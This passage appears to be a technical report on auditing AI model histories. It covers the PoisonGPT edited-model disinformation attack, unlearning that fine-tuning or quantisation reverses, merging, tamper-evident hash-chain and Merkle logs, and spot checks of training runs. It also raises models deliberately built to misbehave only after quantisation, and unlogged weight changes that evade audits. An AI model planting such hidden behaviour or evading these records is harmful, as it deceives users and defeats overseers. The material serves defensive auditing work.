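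In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed how an edit to a model could spread false information. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe using ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

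ToxiGen concerns toxic language and was never likely to catch a false claim about an astronaut, so that comparison is less alarming than it sounds. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the demonstration a promotional stunt as well as a proof of concept, and Mithril was about to launch a provenance tool. Still, the demonstration shows that general benchmarks can't be expected to cover every fact someone might edit. Comparing the file's hash with EleutherAI's would have shown that the two differed.

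Huynh and Hardouin wrote that the model's other facts stayed the same, but later research suggests that editing one fact can disturb others. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give the example of an edit to a political fact that alters an answer about music. They found that an edit tends to disturb the facts whose activations most resemble those of the edited fact, even when the subjects are unrelated. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between this similarity and the size of the disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92. The researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of disturbances, so the correlation would probably be weaker for randomly chosen pairs.

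Their method needs only the unedited model, so a developer can use it before making an edit to choose which "unrelated" facts to test. Without it, the developer would have to guess, and would probably choose facts about similar subjects.

Investigators can sometimes find an edit that nobody recorded. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to output the answer that an edit had inserted, given only the edited weights. On four models with up to 8 billion weights, their method was right for 89% to more than 99% of edits of familiar kinds. However, it required training on 600 example edits, and the main tests involved a single edited fact per model.

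The same researchers also reversed edits without the original weights. A matrix can be split into a sum of simpler matrices, ordered by size, and an edit tends to show up in the largest ones because it has to override information already stored in the model. Removing the 11 largest from the edited matrix restored GPT-2 XL's original answer in 94% of cases. For Qwen2.5, a newer model, the best result was 63%. In one failed case, an edit had changed Qwen2.5's answer for the creator of the BMW 5 Series to Nissan, and the model still answered "Nissan" after the attempted reversal.

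This approach removes legitimate edits along with harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and tried to reverse 50 while keeping the rest. In one test on Mistral-7B, 84% of the facts targeted for reversal went back to the original answer, and 90% of the others kept their edited answer. For Llama 3 8B, edited with a method that changes several layers at once, the figures were 59% and 55%. The researchers also had to know which facts to reverse. Saving an 80-kilobyte file at the time of each edit would have made most of this reversal work unnecessary.

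An invented record for one edit might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent and result | Model 91be; edited model 47d3 |
| Method | ROME, code commit d08b, Wikipedia sample 2fa6 |
| Place | Layer 17, output matrix of the feed-forward block |
| Target statement | "The chancellor of Germany is", from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz |
| Size of the change | 0.4% of the length of the original matrix |
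| Saved change | Two lists of numbers, hash c41e |
| Rewordings | New answer given to 47 of 50 |
| Facts that should also change | 6 of 10 correct, such as the chancellor's party |
| Unrelated facts | 12 of 1,000 answers changed; list attached |
| Reason and approval | Out-of-date answer; approved by the head of model quality, 4 June 2025 |

The "length" of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The spam filter's two weights have a length of 1.7 and the edit to them has a length of 0.42, so the edit changed them by about 25%. An unusually large change would be a reason to test more widely. The target statement matters most to an investigator, who could almost never infer it from a benchmark score.

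### Deleting training data

A person may withdraw consent for a company to use their data, or a court may find that the company should never have had it. The surest remedy is exact unlearning, in which the developer discards the model and trains a new one without the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this with less computation. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Even that can take too much computation for a large model. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights in the hope of coming close to what retraining would have produced. A common method trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while training it on other text to protect its general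 abilities.

Thudi and colleagues show that an auditor cannot verify a deletion by checking whether the weights could have come from training without the data. Training averages the effects of several examples at each step, and different examples can have the same average. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the average of each batch. A batch of 2 and 6 moves the weight to 2, and so does a batch of 3 and 5. If the person who supplied the 6 asks for its removal, the developer can leave the model unchanged and claim to have trained it on 3 and 5, and the weights will be consistent with that claim.

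For real networks, Thudi and colleagues searched for substitute batches that had nearly the same effect as the originals. An auditor who reruns a training step has to tolerate small rounding differences, so a forged batch can go undetected if the difference it makes is within that tolerance. They conclude that a developer can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, even with exact retraining.

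The record of a deletion should include the request, how staff searched for copies of the data, the hash of the dataset afterwards, the code, and the log of the run. A log of the training batches is more convincing if the developer locked its contents before anyone asked for a deletion, because the developer would not yet have known which examples to replace.

Behavioural tests are still useful, but they are better at revealing a failed deletion than at proving a successful one. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight approximate methods that researchers had used to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell much more on the benchmark questions normally used to measure such removal than on other questions about the same topics. A developer who looked only at the usual benchmark might think the model had lost a whole subject when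 it had mostly stopped answering particular questions correctly.

All eight methods also damaged knowledge outside the target. The damage was greatest on subjects close to the target and generally faded with distance, although some methods lowered accuracy on everything. A change record should therefore give separate scores at several distances, for example on anthrax, vaccines and unrelated history. A single average for all other subjects would hide a serious loss in medicine, because it would include thousands of questions about other things.

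Fine-tuning can bring back deleted knowledge, too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberate fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods for removing it within dozens of steps. The most resistant methods withstand several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), this is because unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. Changes to minor components lasted better.

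Harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They trained it further, either on other facts about the forgotten authors or on questions asking for the names of different authors. The name questions brought back far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, the name questions restored some names within a few steps. The other facts restored none, even though they included the forgotten names. The form of the sentences apparently mattered more than their subject. In a separate test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the character.

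This makes later updates harder to review. A reviewer would naturally look for training data on the deleted subject, and could approve a dataset on a different subject that uses the same sentence patterns. It would be safer to attach the deletion tests to the model's lineage and rerun them after every later modification.

Quantisation is one modification that calls for such a test. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but had 83% of it after conversion to 4-bit weights.

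*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) retested 150 unlearned models after 4-bit quantisation, and again after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data. A developer could run both stress tests before declaring a deletion complete. The record should include the fine-tuning settings, because weaker fine-tuning makes the second test easier to pass.

### Keeping evidence of what was erased

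An investigator needs to know what the developer removed, but a log that reproduces the removed text defeats the purpose of removing it. The developer can instead log a hash of each deleted item, and an auditor can check that no item in the new dataset has the same hash. An ordinary hash may not hide a short item, because someone with the hash of a ten-digit phone number could hash all ten billion possibilities and find the match. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret number, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. An independent auditor could hold the key and destroy it at the end of an agreed period.

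A hash check finds only exact copies, so it would miss a cropped photograph or a reworded paragraph. The record therefore also needs a general description of the data, its source, the number of items and the method staff used to find near-copies.

An investigator may need a checkpoint from before a deletion, but that checkpoint can still contain the deleted information. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, makes exceptions to the right to erasure, including for data that someone needs for a legal claim. A developer that kept every old checkpoint indefinitely on that basis would probably be applying the exception too broadly. A more defensible policy would be to take the old weights out of service at once, encrypt them, restrict access to named investigators, and set a date for destroying them. The developer would lose some ability to explain the model's past behaviour once the weights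 were destroyed, and should note this in the record.

Regulators can also order the deletion of a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete any models or algorithms built even partly with data it had unlawfully collected from children. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement under which the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete algorithms developed from images its facial recognition system had collected.

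To obey such an order, a company has to identify every model descended from the affected data. Suppose it trained model A on the data, fine-tuned A into B, merged B with an unaffected model C to make D, and quantised D in three formats. It would have to delete six models: A, B, D and the three quantised copies. If the merge record listed only C as D's parent, a search would stop at B and miss four of them. The company might also have trained a student model on D's answers. It is less clear whether an order would cover the student, but without a record of the distillation nobody would know to consider it.

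### Merging models

Most merging methods are variations on one formula, which *modelDNA* gives for a method called task arithmetic. For two parents it is:

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

B is the weights of the base model, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two parents fine-tuned from it. Subtracting B from a parent's weights gives the change made by fine-tuning. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change goes into the merge.

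In the example below, two teams fine-tune the spam filter. One makes it less likely to flag messages with exclamation marks, and the other makes it less likely to flag messages from known senders. The last column gives the score for the message from the editing example.

| Model | Weight for exclamation marks | Weight for earlier messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.8 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Parent 1 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
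| Parent 2 | 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| Merge with both coefficients at 0.5 | 0.7 | −1.8 | 0.3 |
| Merge with both coefficients at 1 | 0.6 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

The base model, both parents and the merge with coefficients of 0.5 all block the message, but the merge with coefficients of 1 lets it through. A developer who tested only the three original models would not find this fault before releasing the second merge. A record that listed the parents but not the coefficients could describe either merge.

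The base matters for a similar reason. With both coefficients at 1, the result is the sum of the parents minus the base, so rerunning the merge with a slightly different base would give different weights. With both at 0.5, the base cancels out and the result is a plain average of the parents.

A merge includes a share of each parent's fine-tuning changes, along with any faults they introduced. Casper and colleagues list merging among the operations that can impair a model's safety. In a large model, the effect may not be proportional to the coefficient. For example, a hidden behaviour might disappear at 0.3 and return almost in full at 0.6. Merging can also reverse a deletion. If one parent has unlearned a private address that the base and the other parent still contain, a coefficient of 0.5 applies only half of the weight change that removed it.

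Licence conditions can accumulate in the same way. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama 3.1 to start its name with "Llama". If someone merges a Llama 3.1 fine-tune with a model whose licence forbids commercial use, the result may be subject to both conditions, and averaging the weights does not remove either. How far copyright law protects weights is unsettled, so a court might not enforce every such term. A company that uses the merged model still needs to know which terms its makers accepted, and it can't find that out from a record that names only one parent and one licence.

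The developer should log:

- the hashes of the base and every parent, with the licence of each
- the merging method and the version of the software
- every coefficient, including any that vary by layer
- the random seed, if the method uses one
- which parent supplied the tokenizer
- the tests of the merged model, and how many other merges the developer tried

Some details of a merge are easy to leave out of the record. Slerp, which blends two models along a curve, can use a different mixture in each layer, and a single coefficient would not describe such a merge. DARE drops part of each parent's changes at random, so reproducing the merge requires the seed. The number of attempts matters because merges take little compute, which makes it easy to try many. Someone who tries 200 combinations and publishes the one with the highest benchmark score has partly selected for luck, and the score will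 probably overstate how good the model is. An outsider can sometimes recover the coefficients from the weights, but not the number of failed attempts.

### Quantising and converting

Zhang and colleagues give the basic rule for rounding weights in quantisation:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here Δ is the gap between permitted values, w is a weight, N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring signs. If the largest weight is 0.8, the gap is 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits.

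Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.62 to 0.59. Quantising the model to 4 bits rounds both values to 0.6, which erases the change. Quantising to 8 bits rounds them to about 0.619 and 0.588, which preserves most of it. Unlearning often makes much smaller changes than this, because developers want to avoid harming the rest of the model. A change of 0.001 would leave the rounded value the same about 99 times in 100 at 4 bits, and about 84 in 100 at 8 bits.

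Zhang and colleagues suggest that forgotten knowledge returns because the quantised version of the unlearned model ends up very close to the quantised version of the original, which still had the knowledge. Other results mostly agree. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 8-bit versions of Llama 2 7B generally stayed near full-precision performance after unlearning, while 4-bit versions did worst. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that unlearning was generally weaker at 4 bits than at 8.

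Quantisation need not undo a deletion. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that searches for weights at which the knowledge stays forgotten even if the weights are slightly disturbed. The method's results at 4 bits were close to those at full precision, and better in several settings. A developer can only tell whether a given deletion has survived by testing the quantised model.

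The same effect could occur outside unlearning. Any behaviour that a developer has suppressed through small changes to the weights might reappear when rounding removes those changes, including answers that safety training had taught the model to refuse. Casper and colleagues list both quantisation and merging among the operations that can impair safety. Because the rounding rules are public, someone could also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well in tests at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantises it.

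Each quantised version therefore needs its own change record. The record should give the hashes of the parent and the result, the rounding method, the number of bits, the size of the groups that share a value of Δ, and any layers left at higher precision. Some methods also use a sample of text, called a calibration dataset, to help choose how to round. That dataset affects the weights, so the record should include its hash too, even though this process isn't normally called training.

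Software that converts a model to another file format may rearrange its weights. *modelDNA* notes that a common converter to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, reorders some rows of the attention weights in Llama-type models. The model still works because the software that runs it is designed for the new order. But an investigator who compared the two files number by number without knowing this might conclude that they were unrelated. Logging the converter's name and version helps prevent this mistake. After undoing the reordering, *modelDNA* gave a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B a similarity of 0.998 to its parent, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Such a score is good evidence of where the copy came from, but the unlearning results show that even small differences can affect behaviour.

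Tests before release should use the version that customers will receive, running on the same serving software. A company that serves one model at 16, 8 and 4 bits might not want to run hundreds of safety tests three times. It could start with the behaviours that earlier change records list as edited, deleted or suppressed, since those are the most likely to return, and then compare the versions' answers on a broad sample of other prompts. Developers who publish their weights can't test every conversion that other people will make, but they can test a standard 4-bit version and publish the deletion and safety tests for others to run.

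## Keeping the log from being rewritten

A change record helps an investigator only if nobody has rewritten it. Staff with access to an ordinary log file can delete an entry, change a date or regenerate the whole file after an incident. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that, without some protection, these changes would leave no evidence. A developer can't stop every insider from altering a file, but it can link the entries so that alterations can be detected.

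### A chain of four entries

The simplest way to link entries is a hash chain. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and the logging software calculates the entry's own hash from its text and that previous hash together:

hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function, hₙ is the hash of entry n, and ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting word instead.

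Suppose the bank from the earlier example logs four events for its mortgage adapter. It approved the adapter for a two-week pilot but left it in service for 29 days. After customers complain, a manager changes "two-week" to "two-month" in the second entry. The table uses invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after a full rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tune | Run 2291 produced adapter 6d2f | a3f0 | a3f0 |
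| 2. Approval | Adapter 6d2f approved for a two-week pilot | 5c18 | 84e2 |
| 3. Deployment | Adapter 6d2f in service from 4 March | e97b | 0b6d |
| 4. Rollback | Adapter 6d2f withdrawn on 2 April | 20d4 | f735 |

If the manager changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second entry's hash will get 84e2 instead of the 5c18 recorded in the log. The manager can replace 5c18 with 84e2, but the third entry also contains 5c18 as the previous entry's hash. Correcting that changes the third entry's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the fourth. To make the log consistent again, the manager has to rebuild every entry from the second onwards, which changes the final hash from 20d4 to f735.

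Anyone can run the hash function, and rebuilding a log this short takes a fraction of a second. An auditor who saw only the rebuilt file would find nothing wrong with it, but one who had noted the hash 20d4 in April would know that someone had changed the log. To find out which entry had changed, the auditor would need an older copy of the log or a note of the earlier hashes.

Cutting entries off the end is even easier. If the manager deletes the rollback, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain, which ends in e97b. Again, only someone who knew about 20d4 could tell that an entry was missing.

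### Why someone outside must hold the latest hash

A hash chain protects a log only if someone outside the developer's control, such as a regulator, an auditor or a large customer, has a copy of the latest hash. The hash is only 32 bytes long, and the holder cannot read the log entries from it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* describes a system that puts a single hash of the training logs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, while the logs stay with the developer.

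The developer can still freely rewrite anything it logged after it last sent out a hash. If it sends one every Friday, and a model it deployed on Monday causes harm on Wednesday, the developer has two days to change Monday's entry. Sending a hash after each approval and before each deployment would be safer. These events are rare enough to make this practical, even at a company that changes its models every day.

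Some logging machines cannot contact an outside party after every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and protects the log on a machine that an attacker may later take over. The attacker cannot read entries made before the break-in, or alter or destroy them without detection. Methods of this kind typically use a secret key to authenticate each entry, then replace the key with its own hash and erase the old one. An attacker who steals the current key cannot work out earlier ones, but a trusted party who kept the first key can recalculate all the others and check the log. Entries made after the break-in have no such protection. The method is useful against hackers, but it would not protect a regulator from a developer that had kept the first key.

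A dishonest developer could also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each log would match the hashes that its own readers held. To detect this, the readers have to compare hashes, or the developer has to publish them publicly. Outside organisations can also countersign each new hash. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a system in which these organisations first check that the new version of the log only adds to the previous one.

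Somebody has to make these comparisons. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that a log isn't tamper-evident, whatever cryptography it uses, if its operator knows that nobody will check a new entry.

### Checking a large log with a Merkle tree

Checking a hash chain means going through it entry by entry, which is easy for a few thousand model changes but slow for a log that also covers every server start or every answer. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a classic chain. Their prototype needed 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

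The bank's four entries have hashes A, B, C and D. The logging software hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get ABCD, which is called the root. The root depends on every entry, so an outside party needs to hold only the root.

The bank can use an inclusion proof to show the auditor that the approval, entry B, is in the log. It gives the auditor the text of the approval and two hashes, A and CD. The auditor hashes the text to get B, combines it with A to get AB, and combines that with CD. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the approval is in the log exactly as the bank presented it. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. The bank also does not have to show the auditor the other three entries, which may contain trade secrets.

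A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the bank adds three more entries, E, F and G. The software hashes E and F together, then combines the result with G to get EFG, and the new root is the hash of ABCD and EFG. An auditor who holds the old root, ABCD, needs only EFG from the bank to recalculate the new one. If someone had altered the approval in the meantime, the bank's new root would include a different value in place of ABCD and would not match the auditor's result. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) includes an example with a tree of this shape. A proof starting from three entries takes four hashes (C, D, AB and EFG), because the old root covers only part of ABCD.

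Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of this method. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public logs so that a website's owner can spot one that an authority should not have issued. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates, and engineers have adapted the same structure for logs of encryption keys and software packages in the Go programming language.

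A tree can also let the developer delete old entries in a way that others can check. Crosby and Wallach describe attaching attributes to entries, such as the date until which the developer must keep each one. Each branch could then record the latest date among its entries. Once that date has passed, the developer can delete the branch, keep its hash, and prove that nothing was deleted too early. This would suit logs that contain personal data.

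The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted a general design for logs of signed statements about products. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a "transparency service" that checks that a statement meets a stated policy before recording it. A service for AI models could, for example, reject a change record that did not name a parent model. It could confirm that the record contained a hash for the parent, but not that the hash belonged to the real parent.

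### A design for AI developers

Ojewale and colleagues apply these ideas to language models in a design with three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code write an entry when something happens, such as a training run ending or a server's settings changing. The store layer links the entries in a hash chain. The use layer lets auditors check the chain, list everything that happened to one model, compare two releases, and export the relevant entries. Each export can also create a new entry that records who looked at which evidence.

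All entries share a core set of fields. The bank's approval might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| event_id | 2 |
| timestamp | 4 March 2026, 08:30 UTC |
| system | Approval tool |
| actor | Head of mortgage lending |
| event_type | Approval |
| model_id | mortgage-adapter-7, hash 6d2f |
| dataset_id | Version 14 |
| deployment_id | mortgage-chat-pilot |
| details | Two-week pilot; advisers to review every recommendation; test report attached |
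| prev_hash | a3f0 |
| curr_hash | 5c18 |
| sig (optional) | Signature of the head of mortgage lending |

The log records human decisions in three types of entry. An approval permits something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver allows a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation states that, for example, the evaluation is complete. Each entry lists its owner, the reason, the models it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. If the bank had wanted to continue its pilot after two weeks, it could have added a waiver giving the reason. Anyone who finds an honest mistake in the log should likewise add a correction that refers to the original entry, because editing the original would break the chain.

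Industries can add their own rules to the core format. Ojewale and colleagues suggest requiring an approval before any deployment of a high-risk system. Software could enforce this rule automatically, but it should also check when the approval expires, because checking only that one exists would have allowed all 29 days of the bank's pilot.

A model's history often crosses company boundaries, and a supplier may not want to show its log to customers. The design therefore has the supplier sign a pointer that gives the address of its log, the number of the relevant entry, and a few facts it is willing to share, such as the model's hash. The bank stores this pointer in its own log, and an investigator with the authority to see the supplier's records can later use it to find the entry. It would be sensible to include the entry's hash in the pointer as well, because if the supplier later changed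 the entry, it would no longer match the hash held by each customer.

The researchers' prototype is a small open-source Python library. A developer who trains with Hugging Face's standard software can attach it with a few lines of code. It logs the start and end of fine-tuning, the settings, the test scores and each saved checkpoint. Another component registers datasets, and a third logs hashes of the requests and answers that pass through a server. Managers can enter approvals, waivers and attestations from the command line without editing the model's code. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that does not match.

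The prototype keeps the whole log in one file, without encryption or access controls, and its entries have hashes but no signatures. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this is true only if someone else holds the latest hash. Otherwise, the checking function would accept the bank manager's rebuilt log, or a log missing its final entry. The wider design allows for an outside timestamping or transparency service, and a company that adopted the library should add one before relying on the log as evidence. The researchers leave to future work how real developers, auditors and regulators would use such a log.

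### Models that keep learning in service

Some models continue to learn from new data after deployment, so their weights may change thousands of times a day, and nobody can review each update. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a hash chain for such models:

h₀ = H(W₀)

hₜ = H(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(Bₜ))

W₀ is the set of weights the reviewers approved, Wₜ is the set of weights after update t, and Bₜ is the batch of data used for that update. Because the batch is part of the calculation, the developer cannot later claim to have trained on different data without changing the hash. Nagaraj tested the chain on ten updates to a toy model with 24 weights. Adding 0.01 to the weights after the third update changed all eight hashes from the third to the tenth.

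The formula is impractical for a large model because an auditor needs every version of the weights to replay the chain. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so 1,000 updates a day would produce 16 TB. The developer could solve this by using the hash H(Wₜ) in place of Wₜ. An auditor could then replay a day's updates from 64 KB of hashes, and check the full weights only for versions the developer had saved.

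Even so, a list of thousands of hashes says little about which updates mattered. Nagaraj suggests making a log entry only when the model's behaviour has moved past a threshold. The developer and the reviewer agree on a fixed set of test inputs and measure how far the model's answers to them have shifted, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the old probability of each possible answer and q is the new one. Suppose the probability that a model answers "yes" to a question falls from 60% to 50%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. With a threshold of 0.005, this change would create an entry. A fall from 60% to 58% would not, because the divergence is only 0.0008.

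Nagaraj gives two versions of the rule. One adds up the divergences between successive updates, while the other compares the current model with the last one logged. If the probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 50% in ten equal steps, each step has a divergence of about 0.0002. The total is only 0.002, so the first rule would never create an entry. The divergence between 60% and 50% is 0.020, so the second rule would create an entry well before the last step. A developer should use the second rule, because the log is meant to catch gradual drift.

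In a simulation of 500 updates with a threshold of 0.005, a frozen model produced no entries, a slow-learning one produced 29, and a fast-learning one produced 128. The log grows with the amount of change, but a frozen model and a disconnected logger both produce an empty log. Nagaraj treats an unusually long gap between entries as a warning sign. A simple precaution would be to require a signed entry every day, even if it only reports that nothing has passed the threshold.

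Any threshold above zero will miss small enough changes to the weights, because a model's answer probabilities vary smoothly with its weights. Nagaraj proves this for changes in every direction but does not calculate how large the missed changes can be. In a test on the toy model, all 20 changes of size 0.01 stayed below a threshold of 0.001, and none of the 20 changes of size 0.05 did. These figures cannot be extrapolated to a model with billions of weights.

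A change that barely affects the answers will often be harmless, which makes the proof less alarming. The choice of test inputs is probably a bigger practical problem, because a model could change substantially on subjects the inputs don't cover, and the change would not appear in the log.

Either way, someone has to inspect the weights themselves from time to time. Nagaraj recommends designing for these inspections and calculates the longest allowable interval between them by dividing the largest hidden change the reviewer will tolerate by the fastest rate at which hidden changes could build up. If the reviewer will tolerate a change of 0.05 and the weights could drift unnoticed by 0.002 a day, the inspections should be at most 25 days apart. The rate is an assumption, and if it is too low, the inspections will be too far apart. During an inspection, a hash can reveal any difference between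 the weights in service and the latest logged version, provided the inspector knows that the hash came from the weights in service.

### Changes that nobody entered

The main objection to all these methods is that they protect only what is in the log. If an engineer copies altered weights straight onto the bank's servers, the four entries in the chain remain valid and the auditor's copy of the latest hash still matches. Crosby and Wallach list "unlogged activities" by insiders among the threats to a log, but their proofs apply only to events that someone has correctly submitted. Omissions can also be accidental. The Python library by Ojewale and colleagues records a training run only if the engineer remembers to attach the library.

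The most effective response is to make unlogged weights unusable. Certificate Transparency was designed so that browsers would eventually refuse any certificate not in a log, which would force certificate authorities to log all of them. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar check for software that connects language models to outside tools. The software verifies a signed description of each component before running it, then logs the description.

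A model server could do the same. Before loading a model, it would hash the weights and any adapters, request an inclusion proof from the log, and check for an unexpired approval. With this check, the bank's servers would not have loaded the adapter after 18 March, when its two-week approval expired. Servers already running would need to repeat the check every day. Rolling back to an earlier version would be quick if its approval was still valid. For an urgent fix, two senior staff could sign a short waiver, which would leave a record with little delay.

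The comparison with browsers is imperfect because browser makers are independent of most certificate authorities, whereas an AI developer usually controls both its models and the servers that run them. The developer could switch off the check or run a second set of servers without it. The check therefore protects well against careless staff and lone insiders, but poorly against a company that has decided to hide a change. It works better if a separate hosting company runs the servers, or if the hardware can attest to outsiders that the check is active. It doesn't cover models that the developer trains but never deploys.

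A second safeguard is to separate the people who change models from those who keep the log. Engineers could start a training run but not edit the log, while log staff would have no access to the weights. The training platform would write the entries automatically, so hiding a run would require at least two people to cooperate. The log's integrity becomes a security matter when AI agents can write to it or to the systems that feed it. METR advised in October 2026 that observability tools should be treated as security-critical infrastructure. Separation is harder at a small company, where one engineer may do both jobs. At any company, both groups answer to the same management, so it would be better for a neutral organisation to keep the log for high-risk models.

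The developer or an auditor can also compare the log with records kept for other reasons, such as cloud invoices or data from the cluster's scheduling software, which show how long chips were in use. Suppose a cluster was busy for 52,000 chip-hours in March, and the logged runs account for 51,400. The missing 600 might be crashed jobs. But the bank's adapter took only about 20 chip-hours to train, so the gap could also hide 30 runs of that size. Compute records are good at revealing large unlogged training runs but not small ones, and they would almost certainly miss a model edit that took a few minutes on one machine.

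Storage records are better for detecting small changes, because a modified model usually has to be saved before anyone can serve it. An auditor can hash every weight file on the servers and look up each hash in the log. A file with no matching entry needs an explanation, however little computing it took to make. This check would miss an adapter that an engineer loaded into memory and then deleted, unless the servers also logged what they loaded. If the statistical tests described earlier detect a change on a date when the log shows none, the auditor has a reason to ask for the servers' records.

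These comparisons are most convincing when different organisations hold the records. A developer that owns its chips, storage and servers could edit all the records to agree. A cloud company's invoices are much harder for the developer to alter, and the company could directly send the auditor the hash of each weight file it loads. Even if the records match, their entries may be false. For example, a run that the log attributes to dataset version 14 may not have used it.

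## Testing whether a claimed history is true

An investigator who doubts an entry in a developer's log can test it in two ways. If the developer cooperates, someone can repeat or verify part of the training. If the developer refuses or kept nothing to check, the investigator can compare the weights with those of other models. This often reveals which model they were derived from, but little else.

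### Rerunning part of the training

In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, a developer saves checkpoints during training. A verifier picks some of the stretches between checkpoints, reruns them and compares the results with the saved weights. If the developer skipped a stretch or trained it on other data, the rerun should produce weights that differ from the saved ones.

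*SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version, meant for scientists who check one another's training runs:

1. The trainer divides the run into segments. For each one, it saves the weights and optimiser state at the start, the list of examples used, and the weights at the end.
2. After each pass through the data, the trainer hashes these records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root.
3. The verifier draws segments at random, using a number that did not exist before the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.
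4. The trainer keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest.
5. The verifier reruns each chosen segment from its starting checkpoint and measures how far the result is from the saved end weights, relative to how far the weights moved in that segment.

If the trainer knew which segments would be checked before publishing the root, it could do the work honestly for those segments and invent the others. *OVIG* (2026) also has the public task description fix the contents of every batch before training starts. This makes it harder for a developer to claim it trained on a different batch with the same effect, a trick Thudi and colleagues demonstrated. Deleting the unchecked segments saves a lot of storage, but a developer that also wants to help later investigators should keep more checkpoints than the verifier requires.

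The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run is false. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the formula for a run of N steps, of which k are false and the verifier checks s at random:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

A verifier that checks ten randomly chosen steps in a 200-step run has a 5% chance of finding a single false step, a 23% chance of finding at least one of five, and a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten. A 90% chance of finding at least one of five requires 74 checks. The real odds are somewhat better because checking a step means replaying every step since the last checkpoint. In one test with a checkpoint every five steps, ten checks had a 55% chance of replaying at least one of five false steps. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a developer that invented much of its run, but they would probably miss one that altered the weights once.

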